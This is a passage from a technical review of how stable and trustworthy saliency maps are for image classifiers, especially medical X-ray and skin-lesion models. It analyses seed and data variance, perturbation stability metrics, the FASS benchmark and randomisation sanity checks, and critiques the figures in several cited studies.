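| 500 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0003 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

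The table does not support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness degrades critically when data are scarce. Grad-CAM scores higher with 50 training images than with 1,000, and its best score comes at 100. All the scores shrink towards zero as the training set grows.

The likely cause is saturation, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A confidence of 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of 9.2. If masking halves the log-odds, the confidence falls by 0.01, to 0.990. The networks trained on 50 images have a confidence of 0.9922, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.8. Halving those log-odds lowers the confidence by 0.07, to 0.919. The same proportional loss of evidence therefore looks seven times smaller in the more confident network. Measuring the drop in log-odds would have avoided most of this distortion.

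The experiment also doesn't measure explanation variance, because it scores how well each map predicts the effect of masking and never compares maps from different training runs. The article reports no seed count, repeated runs or error bars, and it attributes the peak at 100 images to chance in training. If chance can produce the largest number in the table, it could have produced the smaller differences too. Training length also changes with the amount of data, since at 32 epochs a network trained on 1,000 images gets about twenty times as many updates as one trained on 50.

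The example Grad-CAM maps weakly support the worry. With 50 training images, the maps spread into uninformative areas at the edge, and with 1,000 they concentrated on the central lung. This shows a change in how plausible the maps look, but only in a few examples.

Augmentation brought "no meaningful recovery" in the scores, but they are too saturated to have shown one. The linear model also gives reason to expect little recovery. Mirroring 50 X-rays adds no new patients and at most 50 new directions to the data, so at least 99.8 per cent of the initial randomness would remain. According to the abstract, transfer learning "partially stabilizes explanation fidelity", but the study has no comparison to support this, because every network started from ImageNet weights rather than random ones.

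### Thirteen coral samples and ten thousand brain scans

The clearest evidence about initial weights when data are extremely scarce comes from biological measurements rather than images. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) studied 13 coral samples, six of them exposed to heat, each with 90,579 measurements of genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes. The networks were part of a system in which each laboratory keeps one kind of measurement private and trains its own part of a joint model. Victor ranked the measurements in each part by the size of their gradients and kept the highest-ranked ones.

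Victor compared the selected sets on a scale where 0 is the score expected from random selection and 1 means identical sets. When only the seed changed, the sets scored between 0.00 and 0.06. When only the training samples changed, they scored between 0.13 and 0.30. The ranking therefore depended more on the initial weights than on the data. Even the higher scores are low, given that any two training sets shared 11 of their 12 samples.

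A simple statistical test picks the measurements that differ most between heated and unheated corals. It uses no random numbers, so it scored 1.00 across seeds. But its selection changed noticeably when a single training sample was exchanged, with scores between 0.52 and 0.73 across training sets.

The networks still classified well. Their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.904 with the measurements chosen by gradient and 0.902 with measurements chosen at random under the same settings. Good predictions were therefore not evidence that the measurements chosen by gradient were the important ones.

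Victor's explanation is partly specific to this setup. The learning rate was low and the ranking came after only 20 steps, so the networks' weights had barely changed from their initial values. Longer training might have given the data more influence. But in a linear model with 12 samples and 90,579 inputs, more than 99.98 per cent of the initial randomness would remain after any amount of training.

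The paper also corrects its earlier versions, which reported that combining gradient-based selection with expert weights made training more stable. Victor traced this result to a validation set of one sample. The software could not compute the score it used to decide when to stop training on a single sample, so it evaluated the baseline after one training step. With so few samples, a mistake in the evaluation can easily affect the results more than any real difference between methods.

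Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a much larger dataset, with brain scans from 12,314 people, in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*. They trained neural networks to sort the scans into ten groups by age and sex, and repeated the training 20 times with different random splits of the data. The importance of most brain regions stayed within a narrow range across the repetitions, whether measured by gradients or by hiding one brain network at a time.

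That result is encouraging for large datasets, with some qualifications. Each training set had 10,000 people, and any two sets shared about 81 per cent of them. Abrol and colleagues also averaged the maps over whole regions and many people. They trained networks on as few as 100 people, with 20 repetitions, but used those networks to measure accuracy and computed repeated saliency maps only for networks trained on 10,000. Maps from the networks trained on fewer people would have shown directly how stability depends on the amount of data.

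Other comparisons of training-set sizes are less controlled. In *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization*, one patient's saliency map looked less noisy and closer to the radiologist's diagnosis after the network trained on about 660 patients than after it trained on a smaller set. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* found that the maps of a brain-age model trained on 3,027 people differed considerably from those of one trained on 10,716, but the larger group also came from more studies. Neither comparison repeats the training at each size, so changing only the random seed might have produced similar differences.

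*CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* trained 39 architectures from scratch on seven fractions of each of four medical datasets, five times each, but did not examine saliency maps. Results varied widely when the networks had less than 20 per cent of the data, and the ranking of the architectures was not reliable at any fraction. A single comparison of saliency maps between two small training sets deserves at least as much suspicion as these results.

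### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies the number of images, the choice of images and the seed independently while comparing saliency maps. The children's X-rays that Sharma and colleagues used could support such a study. The training set has 5,216 images, enough for ten subsets each of 50, 100, 200 and 500 images and five of 1,000, with no overlap between subsets of the same size. Training with ten seeds on each of these 45 subsets gives 450 networks. If each network trains for 1,000 batches of 32 images, together they process about 14 million images, counting repeats. That is roughly eleven passes through ImageNet, which is within reach of a small research group.

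For a fixed size, test image and pixel, the score from training set $a$ and seed $b$ can be written as

$$S_{ab} = \mu + D_a + s_b + (Ds)_{ab}$$

where $D_a$ is the effect of the training set, $s_b$ the effect of the seed, and $(Ds)_{ab}$ an interaction, which covers seeds that matter on one training set but not on another. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a model of this kind to separate training seeds, game levels and evaluation noise in tests of game-playing agents. Write $MS_D$, $MS_s$ and $MS_{Ds}$ for the mean squares of the three effects in a standard analysis of variance. The variances are then

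$$\hat\sigma^2_D = \frac{MS_D - MS_{Ds}}{B}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_s = \frac{MS_s - MS_{Ds}}{A}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{Ds} = MS_{Ds}$$

Sampling variance, as defined here, is $\sigma^2_D$, and seed variance is $\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{Ds}$. Counting the interaction $\sigma^2_{Ds}$ as seed variance is a convention. *What causes the test error?* (2020) describes this kind of ordered split as one special case among several, and a different order would count the interaction as sampling variance. Reporting all three variances separately avoids the choice. It would also isolate the effect that Victor saw, because $s_b$ captures what the same initial weights contribute on every training set. The effect of batch order falls mostly in the interaction, because the same shuffle puts different patients in each batch when the training set changes.

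To avoid distorting the result, the engineer should divide the data by patient rather than by image, keep the proportion of pneumonia cases constant, and give all networks the same number of updates or the same final training error. Maps from small training sets can be faint, so the engineer should also measure the variances relative to the magnitude of the mean map and use maps of different patients as a chance level. Averaging every method's map over the same coarse grid would keep Grad-CAM from gaining an advantage through its lower resolution.

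To test the effect of transfer learning, researchers have to repeat the whole experiment with random initial weights, fine-tuned ImageNet weights and frozen ImageNet weights. Adding networks pretrained on other images would show how much of the map comes from the pretraining. If maps from the fine-tuned networks varied little across random seeds but a lot across training samples of 50 images, retraining with new seeds on the hospital's own X-rays would be nearly useless as a check. The heat maps would agree with one another, even though training on X-rays of fifty different children would have changed them all.

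## How much do saliency maps change when the image is slightly altered?

Stability can also be tested with one trained network, by altering the X-ray slightly and comparing the saliency maps from before and after. This takes much less compute than training 450 networks. Researchers have proposed several scores for the change, which differ mainly in what they divide it by.

### Lipschitz estimates, max-sensitivity and relative stability

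Let $S(x)$ be the map that a fixed network and attribution method give for image $x$, and let $\delta$ be a small alteration. The **local Lipschitz estimate**, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert S(x + \delta) - S(x) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

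**Max-sensitivity** is the largest change itself, with no division:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \lVert S(x + \delta) - S(x) \rVert$$

Software can't test every perturbation $\delta$. It tries random ones or searches for one that changes the saliency map a lot, so the largest change it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity can differ greatly for networks with ReLU units, because the gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. If the input is −0.001, a change of just over 0.001 switches the unit on, so the Lipschitz estimate is nearly 1,000 while max-sensitivity is 1. As the starting input gets closer to zero, the Lipschitz estimate grows without limit while max-sensitivity stays at 1.

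Both scores also depend on the units of the map. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues proposed three relative measures in 2022 that avoid this. Each expresses the change in every pixel's score as a fraction of the original score, and takes the overall size of those fractions:

$$r(x') = \left\lVert \frac{S(x) - S(x')}{S(x)} \right\rVert$$

**Relative input, representation and output stability** then divide by the change in the pixels, in a hidden layer's activations $h$, and in the logits $z$, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities:

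$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(x')}{\left\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(x')}{\left\lVert \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \right\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(x')}{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert}$$

The maximum runs over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class, and a small constant replaces any denominator that is too close to zero. Lower values mean more stability. The last two measures help locate the cause of a change. If the map changes a lot while the hidden layer and the logits barely change, the attribution method has probably magnified an unimportant difference between the images.

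Dividing each pixel's change by its original score gives great weight to faint pixels. In the hospital's first map, $(10, 8, 3, 2, 1)$, if noise lowers the first score from 10 to 9, the relative change is 0.1. If it instead raises the last score from 1 to 2, the relative change is 1, even though the absolute change is the same and the last region hardly shows on the heat map.

### From attacks to ordinary noise

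Research on altered images began with deliberate attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, traces it to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who showed in 2019 that minor changes to an image could substantially alter its saliency map. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the map match a chosen target without changing the prediction.

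Those results describe a worst case that somebody has searched for. Under ordinary sensor noise the typical change matters more, and for small noise there is a formula. Suppose $\delta$ has mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the map is smooth near $x$, then $S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + J\delta$, where $J_{ij} = \partial S_i / \partial x_j$ records how pixel $j$ affects the score of pixel $i$. The covariance of the map is then approximately

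$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[S(x + \delta)\big] \approx J \Sigma J^\top$$

The network $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ multiplies a lung pixel, $x_1$, by a heart pixel, $x_2$. Its input gradient, with signs kept, is $(x_2, x_1)$, so $J$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. If the noise has variance 0.01 in the lung pixel and 0.04 in the heart pixel, the lung pixel's score has variance 0.04 and the heart pixel's has 0.01. Noise in one part of an image can therefore change the map elsewhere.

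For the input gradient, $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the formula says that maps are unstable where the network's output curves sharply. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound of the same kind for a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$:

$$\lVert S(x') - S(x) \rVert \leq \sup |H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

This bound requires a smooth activation function $H$, which excludes ReLU.

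Monte Carlo sampling, the alternative to the formula, adds random noise many times and computes the covariance of the resulting maps. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compared the two approaches on a small network for handwritten digits and another that predicts cars' fuel consumption from a table of features. They used five attribution methods and noise with standard deviations from $10^{-6}$ to 0.5. They scored each result by dividing the trace of the covariance matrix by both the squared length of the original map and its number of entries.

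On the digits, the variance given by the formula matched the sampled variance only for occlusion. For the four gradient-based methods, the sampled variance stopped falling once the noise dropped below a certain level. It stayed high even at a noise level of $10^{-6}$, where the formula predicts almost no variance. This plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU from the network.

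A single ReLU shows how this can happen. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ at $x = 0$ is $w$ if the noise is positive and 0 if it is negative, so its variance is $w^2/4$ however small the noise is. At a noise level of $10^{-6}$, this matters only for units almost exactly at their switching point, which may be common in the uniform black background of a digit. The formula can't describe such a jump. A little way from the switching point, $J$ is zero, so the predicted variance is zero too. If $J$ is estimated across the switching point, the predicted variance is huge because the jump is divided by a tiny step.

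Sampling also takes less computation for images. Chiaburu and colleagues estimated $J$ by changing one input value at a time, which takes 2,352 maps for a small colour image of a digit and would take 150,528 for an image 224 pixels square. A thousand random draws are enough to estimate the variance of one pixel's score to within about 5 per cent if the scores are roughly normal. The formula's advantage is that the same $J$ can be used for every noise level. It is still useful to compare its prediction with a sampled value, because a large gap shows that the map does not change smoothly with noise.

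### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Cameras and scanners alter images in other ways besides adding noise. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tested five alterations: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel horizontal shift, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, Gaussian noise, and strong JPEG compression. It applied them to about 70,000 photographs from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of scenes with several objects), using three convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

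The suite, FASS for short, compares two maps only if the network's top class is the same for both images. If the top classes differ, the maps explain different classes, and a faithful method should produce different maps. The relative measures above already have this condition, but many earlier stability tests don't. FASS also reports retention, the share of image pairs that meet the condition.

Each pair of maps is scored on SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index of the top 100 entries, and the composite is the average of the three. The results here are for ImageNet, averaged over networks and alterations. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the image.

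| Method | SSIM | Rank score | Spearman correlation it implies | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of attribution method affects stability more than the choice of network does, and that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise.

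FASS converts a Spearman correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho + 1)/2$ before averaging, and its composite scores can be reproduced only if the printed rank scores are already converted. Unrelated maps then score 0.5, and LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. LIME therefore does poorly at preserving the order of importance as well as the position of the regions, although the article treats 0.582 as a sign that the order is roughly preserved. LIME's top-100 overlap also means little, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. With about 100 superpixels per image, each covers about 500 pixels, so the top 100 pixels are an arbitrary choice among ties.

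The retention rates have larger problems. By type of alteration, they average 30.9 per cent for rotation, 0.1 for shifts, 0.8 for brightness, 34.5 for noise and 1.0 for JPEG, which gives an overall average of 13.5. By dataset, they average 11.5 per cent for CIFAR-10, 63.3 for ImageNet and 28.9 for COCO, which gives 34.6. Both sets supposedly cover the same full grid of conditions, so their overall averages should agree. The highest rates listed for the five alterations average only 40.8 per cent, below ImageNet's 63.3, so the first set cannot include ImageNet. Leaving ImageNet out doesn't reconcile the two sets either, because CIFAR-10 and COCO alone average 20.2 per cent, not 13.5.

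The number of pairs is also unclear. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives 553 as the smallest number in any condition, yet some of its retention rates are 0.0 per cent, and its supplement warns that conditions with less than 0.1 per cent retention rest on very few pairs. The composite score for Grad-CAM on ImageNet is 0.722 in the table, but the text gives 0.790 for the network with the lowest score.

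The near-zero rates probably come from the setup rather than from the alterations. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their output layers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and received 32-pixel images enlarged sevenfold. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so if blurring a picture of a dog changes the predicted breed, that counts as a changed prediction. For COCO, a new 80-output layer replaced the old one, and the networks had no further training, so the "classes" were presumably arbitrary combinations of features.

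Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reply that the comparison stays fair because the same output layer processes both images. The comparison is fair, but the maps then explain a decision that nobody trained the network to make. On COCO, Grad-CAM still reached a composite score of 0.671 and Integrated Gradients 0.444, close to their ImageNet scores. If the output layer really was random, a network can score high on stability in this benchmark without having learned the classes.

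If an object is rotated by 15 degrees, a good map should rotate with it. Stability under a rotation $\tau$ should therefore be measured by comparing $S(f, \tau(x))$ with $\tau(S(f, x))$, leaving out the corners that the rotation exposes. The article's formulas instead compare $S(f, \tau(x))$ with $S(f, x)$, and the article notes that geometric changes break the alignment between pixels. Gajjar, in *FASS.app*, lists an alignment step in the framework, but the article describes none, so it is uncertain whether the maps were rotated back before they were compared.

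If the maps were not aligned before comparison, rotation would look worse than noise and Grad-CAM would look better than Integrated Gradients regardless of how the networks behaved, so both main results are in doubt. A point 50 pixels from the centre moves 13 pixels under this rotation. That is enough to destroy any match in the fine speckle of Integrated Gradients, even if the map followed the object perfectly. A Grad-CAM cell in the convolutional networks is 32 pixels wide, so much of its map would still overlap. The composite scores for geometric and photometric changes differ by only 0.06. Two of the datasets retained so few shifted or brightened images that this is largely a comparison of rotation with noise.

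*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to produce saliency maps that highlight the same evidence before and after a horizontal flip. This made the maps more stable but slightly reduced accuracy.

Checking that the top class is unchanged before comparing maps is still sound practice, but the check could be improved. A network can keep its top class while its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.4, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge, so a limit on the change in confidence would be stricter. The check also favors networks whose top class changes often, because they are scored only on their easiest images. Comparing networks only on images where they all keep their top class would remove this advantage.

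### Skin, retinas and children's chests

Repetto and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on datasets of retinal scans, children's chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on each dataset.

The images were altered in two ways. The first was an attack that lowers the saliency scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, while a penalty keeps the predicted class the same. It could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full range, which is too little to see. The second was ordinary damage from lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise.

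Besides SSIM and the straight-line distance between maps, they used a new measure, convolution density agreement. It blurs each map over 3 × 3 pixels, rescales it to sum to 1, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, from 1. Two maps that mark neighbouring pixels therefore still count as somewhat similar. These are the results for ResNet50 on skin lesions:

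| Alteration | Grad-CAM++: agreement | SSIM | Distance | SmoothGrad: agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.3 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| JPEG | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Speckle | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.6 |

Repetto and colleagues name SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks overall, and find Grad-CAM++ robust to ordinary damage but weaker against attacks. But SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same after a targeted attack as after a mild loss of contrast. SmoothGrad adds random noise on every run, so much of the difference between two maps may come from that noise and would appear even if the image had not changed. Running it twice on the original image would show how much difference the noise alone produces. Noise can't explain all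 of the difference, because stronger attacks did change SmoothGrad's maps further.

The measures also give conflicting results for vision transformers. For one transformer under JPEG compression, maps from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers, had an agreement of 0.59 and an SSIM of 0.76. Maps from LibraGrad, which corrects the gradients inside transformers, had a higher agreement (0.79) but a lower SSIM (0.42).

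The attack algorithm accepts an altered image only if the predicted class stays the same, so the attack results cover only unchanged predictions. Repetto and colleagues describe no such filter for ordinary damage. Under JPEG compression, ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 0.91 to 0.77, so at least 14 per cent of its predictions must have changed. The contrast test is more informative because ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 0.90. Its Grad-CAM++ maps barely changed in that test, but the SSIM for ConvNeXt's maps was only 0.58, even though its accuracy also held.

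### Training for steadier maps

If instability comes from sharp curvature, a developer can try to train a smoother network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a small smoothing block, which blurs the feature maps after the first layers with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter and adds the blurred maps to the originals. It compares three versions of each network, and each network is trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 or Imagenette.

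Adversarial training made the maps more alike, by SSIM, when the images received noise that left the prediction unchanged, and smoothing improved this further. Relative output stability, where lower is better, moved the other way:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | ROS, input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
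| | ROS, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROS, input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ROS, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROS, input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROS, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Smoothing recovers only part of the loss. Ordinary training has the best value in all six comparisons. However, another table in the article gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, and with that figure ordinary training would be best in only five.

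The article interprets the higher ROS values as a sign that the maps fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. But ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can also rise when the maps become more stable. Adversarial training makes a network's output steadier, which shrinks the denominator. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 40 per cent and its logits by 2, giving a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to 0.5, the ratio doubles to 0.4. Adversarial training also concentrates the maps on fewer pixels, and the faint pixels that remain inflate relative changes. Reporting the numerator and the denominator separately would show which of these happened.

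Accuracy drops by about 10 percentage points on two datasets and by 25 or more on Imagenette. In the same article, 65 graduate students rated input-gradient maps for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 images. When asked whether the map made them trust the classification, they gave an average of 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and smoothing, even though the latter were wrong about twice as often.

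### Stability as a filter

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses the stability of saliency maps to decide how to treat individual training images. It aims to stop a melanoma classifier from relying on the skin around a lesion. The method uses saliency maps to separate the lesion from its background, repaints the background with synthetic skin of another tone, and retrains the network on both versions of the image.

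A bad map would put the repainting in the wrong place, so they screened the maps first. They added faint noise to each image three times, computed a Grad-CAM map each time, and averaged the three maps' SSIM scores against the original map. Of 3,000 images, 744 (24.8 per cent) scored below their threshold of 0.7. They kept these images but gave each two repainted versions instead of one, with a wider range of skin tones.

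A second check found that 1,559 maps (52 per cent) had more than 40 per cent of their saliency in the border of the image. Even if all 744 unstable maps were among them, at least 815 maps (27 per cent) were stable and still had this much saliency in the border. Attia and Mukherjee don't give the border's width. If it were more than about 11 per cent of the image on each side, even a completely uniform map would exceed 40 per cent. The result is still plausible, because many of the photographs contain a measuring ruler in one corner, which the maps highlight strongly. A little noise doesn't remove the ruler, so a map that marks it can be very stable.

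The screen tests Grad-CAM maps, but the masks for repainting come from Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients. Stability under one method can't be assumed for another, as Elangovan and Ting argue.

After retraining, changing only the skin tone of the background reversed the classifier's diagnosis in 5.4 per cent of cases, down from 19.8 per cent. But random backgrounds preserved accuracy on repainted images about as well as realistic skin tones did, and Attia and Mukherjee attribute the gain to replacing the background. They did not compare their treatment of unstable images with discarding them, so the benefit of the stability screen itself is unknown.

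### Why a noise test can't replace retraining

All of these tests keep the network fixed. If the network and the noise both vary, the variance of one pixel's score splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_i) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}_\delta(S_i \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[S_i \mid f]\big)$$

Adding noise to an image estimates the first term for a single network. Estimating the second term, which contains seed variance and sampling variance, requires several networks.

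The first term can be zero while the second is large. A linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ has the same input gradient, $w$, for every image, so its Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative stability are all zero, the best possible score. Both linear models trained earlier on a single image would therefore pass any noise test. But because they started from different weights, their maps were $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.22, and one marks the lung while the other marks the heart.

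Adding noise to the weights is not a substitute for retraining either. Chiaburu and colleagues also did this, and describe it as approximating the variation between models trained on the same data. The formula $J \Sigma J^\top$, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights, matched sampling for every attribution method. But they added noise only to the last layer, which has 640 weights in the digit classifier, and stayed close to one trained solution. Retraining changes every layer and can end at a solution too far from the first to reach by adding a little noise.

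## Does a stable map tell the truth about the model?

The two linear models trained on one image had opposite maps, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, and each map was correct for its model. An attribution method that returned the average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, for both models would be perfectly stable, but its map would be wrong for both.

A short inequality covers the general case. Suppose $T(f)$ is the ideal map of what network $f$ used on an image, and $S(f)$ is the map that an attribution method returns. For two networks, let $D$ be the distance between the ideal maps, $d$ the distance between the returned maps, and $e$ and $e'$ the errors of the returned maps. The triangle inequality then gives

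$$|D - d| \leq e + e'$$

In the example $D$ is 1.13, and averaging makes $d$ zero, so the two errors must add up to at least 1.13.

If nothing relevant has changed, as between two runs of LIME on the same network and image, $D$ is zero and the errors add up to at least $d$. Instability then means that at least one map is wrong. But no value of $d$ puts an upper limit on the errors, because even when $D$ and $d$ are both zero, the two maps can be wrong in the same way.

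### Maps that ignore the model

*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) uses two maps of this sort as controls. Fake-CAM gives every image the same map, with a score of 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner. The other is a single blob in the centre. The paper compares both with seven real methods on a ResNet50 network, using 50 photographs with records of where people looked.

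Both controls had a Lipschitz estimate of zero, the best possible, compared with 0.64 for input gradients and 9.05 for Guided Backprop. The central blob also correlated better with where people looked than five of the seven real methods, because photographers tend to centre their subject. A map can therefore be stable and plausible even if it doesn't depend on the network.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a stability measure that detects such maps. It treats each map as the weights of a linear prediction of the class score near its image, then measures how much the predictions from two neighbouring images differ halfway between them. Fake-CAM scored 3.70 and input gradients scored 0.00, where lower is better. Because the measure uses the network's output, it partly tests faithfulness. It ranked the seven real methods in the same order as a measure of how well each map predicts the score nearby.

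A map of zeros can also do well on this test. It predicts that the score never changes, which is almost correct when the noise is too faint to affect the score. Fake-CAM fails the test largely because its constant value is 1 instead of 0.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector's output is hard to recognise as an empty explanation because objects have edges, so the map looks sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues found that edge detection produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two tests to expose methods that behave like edge detectors.

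In the first test, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compares each new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps did not, even when every weight was random.

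In the second test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains the network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The maps from input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

A network with one convolutional layer shows where the edges come from. It slides a 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

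$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{r} w_r \, a_{p+r}$$

where $r$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, counted from its centre, and $a$ is 1 for a unit that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. In a uniform area, the units around every pixel have the same pattern, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with random weights too.

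The weight test and a retraining test both change the weights, but their expected results are opposite. Retraining should not change the map if the network still works in the same way, while randomising the weights should produce a map that no longer resembles the original. High similarity between the maps of retrained networks therefore means little until we know how similar a random network's map is to the trained networks' maps.

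### What can a randomisation test establish?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images can make a saliency method fail a sanity check. When a digit is the only thing in an image, a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, so correct maps of the two would look alike. The task confounds the comparison because it affects both the trained network and the images used for the check.

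Saliency methods can be tested on tasks where training should change which part of the image a network relies on. In one such test, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, both to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backprop marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another test, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. After fine-tuning, Guided Backprop marked only the relevant photograph.

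So Guided Backprop does depend on the network in some settings. But Yona and Greenfeld mostly rely on example maps judged by eye, and Guided Backprop's success on a constructed task doesn't help a hospital if the method gives the same map for its images with random weights as with trained ones. They accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but conclude that this condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

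Another objection, from Binder and colleagues, is that if the lower layers of a network don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after the upper layers change. When they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still marked the outline of a fish but not the surface of a lake.

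Strong activations tend to remain influential even when the weights above them are random. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger group's positive contribution is at most about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, randomising a layer may barely change the output, because these connections carry signals around it.

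A noisier method can also look better in this test, because random maps never resemble the original. Binder and colleagues found that this put the test in conflict with another on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backprop and LRP did badly under randomisation, but they predicted how blurring the highest-scoring regions would change the output better than input gradients and Integrated Gradients did. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test. Even a yes-or-no test needs a sensible similarity score, because cosine similarity and rank correlation gave opposite answers in Angelakis's test.

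*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test with a randomised network as the null model. Other null models, such as partly trained networks, can be used to answer other questions. The paper calls correcting the false discoveries that such tests detect "a low bar". A map that depends on the network's weights can still misdescribe what they do.

### Equally good networks, different reasons

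A map can also change for a good reason. The **Rashomon effect** is the existence of many models that perform about equally well but rely on different features. It takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and according to *Can we Agree?* (2023), Leo Breiman brought it into statistics in 2001. If $f^*$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ and $L$ is the loss, the **Rashomon set** is

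$$R_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

Both linear models belong to this set for any $\varepsilon$, because each fits its training image perfectly.

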